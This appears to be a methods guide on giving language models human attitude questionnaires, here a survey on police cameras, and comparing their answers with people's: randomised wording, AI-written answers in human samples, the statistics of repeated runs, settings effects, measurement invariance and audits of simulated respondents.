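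The experience item (I) comes last so that it can't influence the ratings. The researcher should omit it when asking for the model's own answers.

### Random assignments

Every person should get a randomly chosen version of the questionnaire:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Order of A and B | Either one first |
| Order of the options | From 1 to 10, or from 10 to 1 |
| Wording of A and B | Five versions with the same meaning |
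| Open probe (C) | None, before the ratings, or after them |
| Robberies solved with cameras (H) | 16, 20 or 30 |
| Order of the reasons and of the changes in G | Random |

The five wordings should differ only in details, such as "24 hours a day" instead of "day and night" or "oppose or support" instead of "support or oppose". A probe before the ratings should ask about both sides.

A sample of 200 people doesn't have to fill every combination, because each comparison averages over the other differences. But it can detect only large effects. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 and a third of the people get the probe first, the difference between their mean rating and everyone else's has a standard error of about 0.37, so only a difference of roughly 0.7 or more would stand out from chance.

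The simplest way to match the versions is to run the model once for each person, using the wording and order that person received. The definitions, labels, "don't know" options, earlier questions and language should also be the same. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit of simulated respondents, switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English changed the models' average answer to an item by 0.26 points on five- or seven-point scales. Repeating the questionnaire in the same language changed the average by only 0.05 points.

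Some differences are unavoidable, since a model may need a description of a person and instructions about the answer format. The researcher should publish these and decide how to turn the output into a rating before seeing any results. *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 audit by the same researchers, shows how much that decision can matter. It includes "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. One of them, Jev 1.13, would have ranked 27th among 47 ordinary language models using its rounded average answer, and 5th using its most probable answer.

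### AI answers in the human sample

Some of the people may give AI-written answers. Xu and Malkin tested this in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) with a survey about drones and privacy, a topic close to police cameras. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 Americans through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another online platform, and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted.

Researchers flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied the questions and pasted in long outside text, or who pasted something for every open question. In the basic five-minute survey, 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk met at least one of these criteria. The flags don't prove that AI wrote the answers, because some people may have written their own answers elsewhere and others may have used AI only to improve their English.

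None of the 50 Prolific users whom the researchers asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, compared with four of the 50 in the basic survey. This difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Flagged people wrote longer answers to a question about how drone operators should handle their data (a median of 31 words, against 12 for everyone else), and their answers were more alike. Only 11% of them wanted the data deleted, compared with 30% of the others. On the multiple-choice questions, they were less likely to support strict rules on data. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether AI had chosen those answers or people had clicked carelessly. Careless clicking is plausible, because only 67% of flagged people passed an easy comprehension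 question, compared with 91% of the others.

AI answers in the human sample can make a model look more human than it is. Suppose people would average 5 on the camera item and the model averages 7. If AI answered for 8% of the sample and also averaged 7, the measured human average would be 5.16, only 0.16 too high. If it answered for 84%, the measured average would be about 6.7, and most of the difference between people and the model would disappear.

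The researcher should therefore ask people taking the camera survey not to use AI, record pasting with their consent, and ask at the end whether they used AI, making clear that the answer won't affect their pay. She should report the results with and without the flagged people. She should also watch for AI agents that can fill in a whole survey in a browser. Xu and Malkin collected their data before such agents were widely available, so their figures may be too low for surveys today.

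### Why runs are not respondents

It is tempting to treat 200 runs of a model like 200 people. This invented example shows what goes wrong. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values:

| What the researcher averages | Standard deviation | Number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from different people | 2.5 | 200 | 0.18 |
| Ratings from runs of one prompt | 0.4 | 200 | 0.03 |
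| The model's average ratings for different wordings | 0.8 | 5 | 0.36 |

The 0.03 means that another 200 runs of the same prompt would give almost the same average. It doesn't mean that the researcher knows the model's view six times as precisely as the public's. The 200 people differ from one another and can represent a larger population, while the runs are more like asking Dana the same question 200 times and wiping her memory after each answer.

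If the model's average typically moves by 0.8 when the wording changes, more runs of one wording won't reduce that uncertainty. For a claim about how the model rates these cameras in general, 0.36 is the better measure of uncertainty. Spreading the 200 runs over 20 wordings would reduce it to about 0.18. These figures are rough because nobody has defined the full set of acceptable wordings to sample from. The human average may also depend on the wording, so people should get different versions too.

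Adding personas doesn't fully solve the problem. Doudkin's panels of 500 contained only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions, because many personas had the same four characteristics. Allowing for this typically made the confidence intervals 2.3 times as wide. Adding personas also can't reduce an error that the model makes for every persona. Combining models may not help either. In the August audit, the averaged answers of all 37 models resembled the real data less than any single model's answers did.

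### How prompts and settings change the result

The temperature setting and whether a model reasons before giving its rating can determine whether it seems to share a country's values. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. The models gave either a number alone or a justification followed by a number. The software either always picked the most probable token or picked tokens partly at random.

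Libovický converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between a model's answers and a country's average answers. By this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral 7B justified its answers first, its distance from the United States was 0.022 with random picking and 0.188 without it. Depending on whether random picking was used, the model could therefore seem about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians.

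Libovický recommends asking for justifications first, random picking and at least 100 runs, since the averages took about that many to settle. Random picking brought the average answers closer to the American ones in every comparison. Justifications helped three of the models when combined with random picking, but they raised EuroLLM's distance from 0.059 to 0.125. However, a researcher who wants to know how similar a model is to people can't choose settings because they give a closer match.

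### Equal averages with different structure

Libovický also compared how answers to different questions correlate. In some countries, for example, people who want religion to play a larger role may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Structural distance measures how much these correlations differ between two groups. It was between 0.64 and 0.95 for pairs of countries, and between 1.1 and 2.1 for models compared with people. Mistral's closest match to the American averages had a structural distance of 1.62.

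Part of this difference may come from the method. The human correlations describe differences between people, while the models' describe differences between runs. The models also answered all the questions in one conversation, so they could have copied their earlier answers.

The more general requirement is measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in both groups. A common formula for an answer *x* to one item is

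*x* = τ + λ*A* + error

Here *A* is the respondent's attitude, with 0 as neutral. The answer expected from a neutral respondent is τ, and λ is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude becomes one unit more favourable. Researchers usually test whether the same items belong together in both groups, then whether each item has the same λ in both, and then whether it has the same τ. They can compare the groups' average attitudes only if all three hold.

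Suppose τ is 5.5 and λ is 1.5 for people, but 6.5 and 0.5 for personas. Supporters with an attitude of 1 then average 7 in both groups. Among opponents with an attitude of −1, people average 4 and personas average 6. A survey of mostly supporters would show nearly equal averages and hide how badly the model represents opponents.

The questionnaire includes D because a single item can't reveal this. The test needs many respondents with different attitudes, so it can compare people with personas but can't assess one model's own answers. It may be impractical even for personas. The August audit tried a similar test but dropped it because the calculations often failed to reach a solution with so few respondents.

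A study of many models can at least look for shared structure in the models' own answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mindfulness and personality. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, and those at the other end with socially desirable statements.

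Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in how readily they claim to have experiences. This is only a partial explanation, because six item properties, including these two, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension. The camera item asks about a policy, so it is probably less affected by this problem than "I feel safer when I see a camera" would be.

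### Two audits of simulated respondents

The two audits compared more than averages. In the first, 37 models received up to 11 facts, such as age, job and education, about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, and answered 68 items about each employee's work and attitudes to change. The researchers compared these answers with those of all 263 people in the original survey. They combined five measures into a score from 0 to 1: the spread of answers, the correlations between items, reliability, differences between groups, and an indirect link from attitudes to job performance through engagement.

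| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.89 |
| Statistical program based on the other 163 people | 0.82 |
| Best language model, MiniMax M3 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 37 models' answers | 0.56 |

The statistical program, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how often people choose each answer and how strongly their answers correlate. It doesn't process the meaning of the questions. Unlike the language models, it had the advantage of using real people's answers to the same survey. But its score shows that realistic correlations don't require anything like an attitude.

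A single score doesn't show every difference between human and simulated answers. A real person's answers varied more from item to item (a standard deviation of 1.19 points) than a simulated person's did (0.79 points). The researchers also chose seven indirect links for which the human data gave no clear evidence, and the simulated data appeared to show four of them. Somebody using simulated answers to look for new hypotheses could easily follow up links that don't exist.

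The October audit tested 47 ordinary language models and 14 decision models on the same survey. The average correlation between items was 0.22 for people and typically 0.36 for the ordinary models, so simulated people were too consistent. The researchers also scored a second group of 100 real people against the first. Their overall score averaged 0.79, and eight language models scored higher. With samples this small, the overall score can't separate the best models from real people.

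No language model predicted individuals' answers better than a forecast that ignored the individual and used only how often other people had chosen each answer. This is partly because age, job and education are weak predictors of how somebody will answer these questions. A statistical model fitted to 163 real people, using the same facts about them, improved on that forecast by only 1.0%. A researcher who wants to predict Dana's rating therefore needs to know what Dana has said.

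Newer models weren't better at imitating people. In 8 of 10 product lines, the newest release scored lower than the release in the earlier audit, and in five the drop was larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus fell from 0.74 for version 4.8 to 0.61 for version 5.5, although most of that drop came from the least reliable of the five measures. Both audits used one small Lithuanian survey, and the ordinary models ran with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Even so, a researcher who switches to a newer model should repeat the comparison with people.

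### The case for asking models

Researchers still have good reasons to give models human questionnaires. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* that the opinions models express can influence people who use them, for example, to help with writing. Testing those opinions can also reveal biases from the training text. The review recommends using the four stages to examine how models answer, while remembering that models aren't human.

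The August audit offers some support. When the researchers changed a persona from an ordinary employee to a manager, or the reverse, the models' answers moved by an average of 0.49 of a human standard deviation, almost always in the right direction, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing the persona's gender had almost no effect, and the real men and women hardly differed either. A model may therefore be useful in a pilot study for guessing which groups will differ.

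However, the apparent similarity depends on settings, and the items may measure something different in a model than in people. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to what a model says in ordinary conversations. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the risks are particularly serious when researchers use simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. They want researchers to report the number of human respondents in every survey that uses AI.

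The camera questionnaire is therefore worth giving to a model to learn how the model's answers change with the facts, the wording or the persona, but not to find out how many people in a city support the cameras.

### From a difference to a stage

Before explaining a difference between people and a model, the researcher should compare two random halves of the human sample. With 100 people in each half and a standard deviation of 2.5, the two averages will often differ by 0.35 by chance. If the model predicts each person's answers, retesting some of the people gives a rough idea of how accurate it could be.

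If the difference is larger than that, its pattern may suggest a stage to investigate:

| What the researcher observes | Stage it suggests | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings fall when the cameras recognise faces, but the model's don't | Comprehension | Ask the model which of several described cameras each item covers |
| The model supports the cameras but also says switching them off would be good | Comprehension or response | Reword the reversed item, and swap the order of its options |
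| The difference appears only after questions about crime | Retrieval | Ask the item alone, and after neutral questions |
| Mentioning privacy in a description changes the ratings far more than privacy matters among people | Retrieval or judgment | Remove privacy from the description |
| People and personas name the same reasons but give different ratings | Judgment | Vary the number of robberies solved and compare how quickly preferences change |
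| Personas are in the right order, but nearly all choose 4 to 7 | Response | Ask for a probability for every option |
| The difference changes when the options are reversed | Response | Report each order separately and try free text |
| Averages match, but the model's items correlate more strongly | No single stage | Ask the items in separate conversations, and shorten the persona |

Some response patterns could arise at more than one stage, but further data can help identify which. In the October audit, people averaged 1.86 on a five-point scale for "I usually resist new ideas", while Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86. The model was probably misreading reversed statements like this one, which is a comprehension problem. A general habit of agreeing is less likely because the model agreed slightly less than people did with statements worded in the usual direction.

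Retrieval and judgment are harder to separate in a model than in a person, because removing the mention of privacy from Dana's description shows only whether the predicted rating depended on it.
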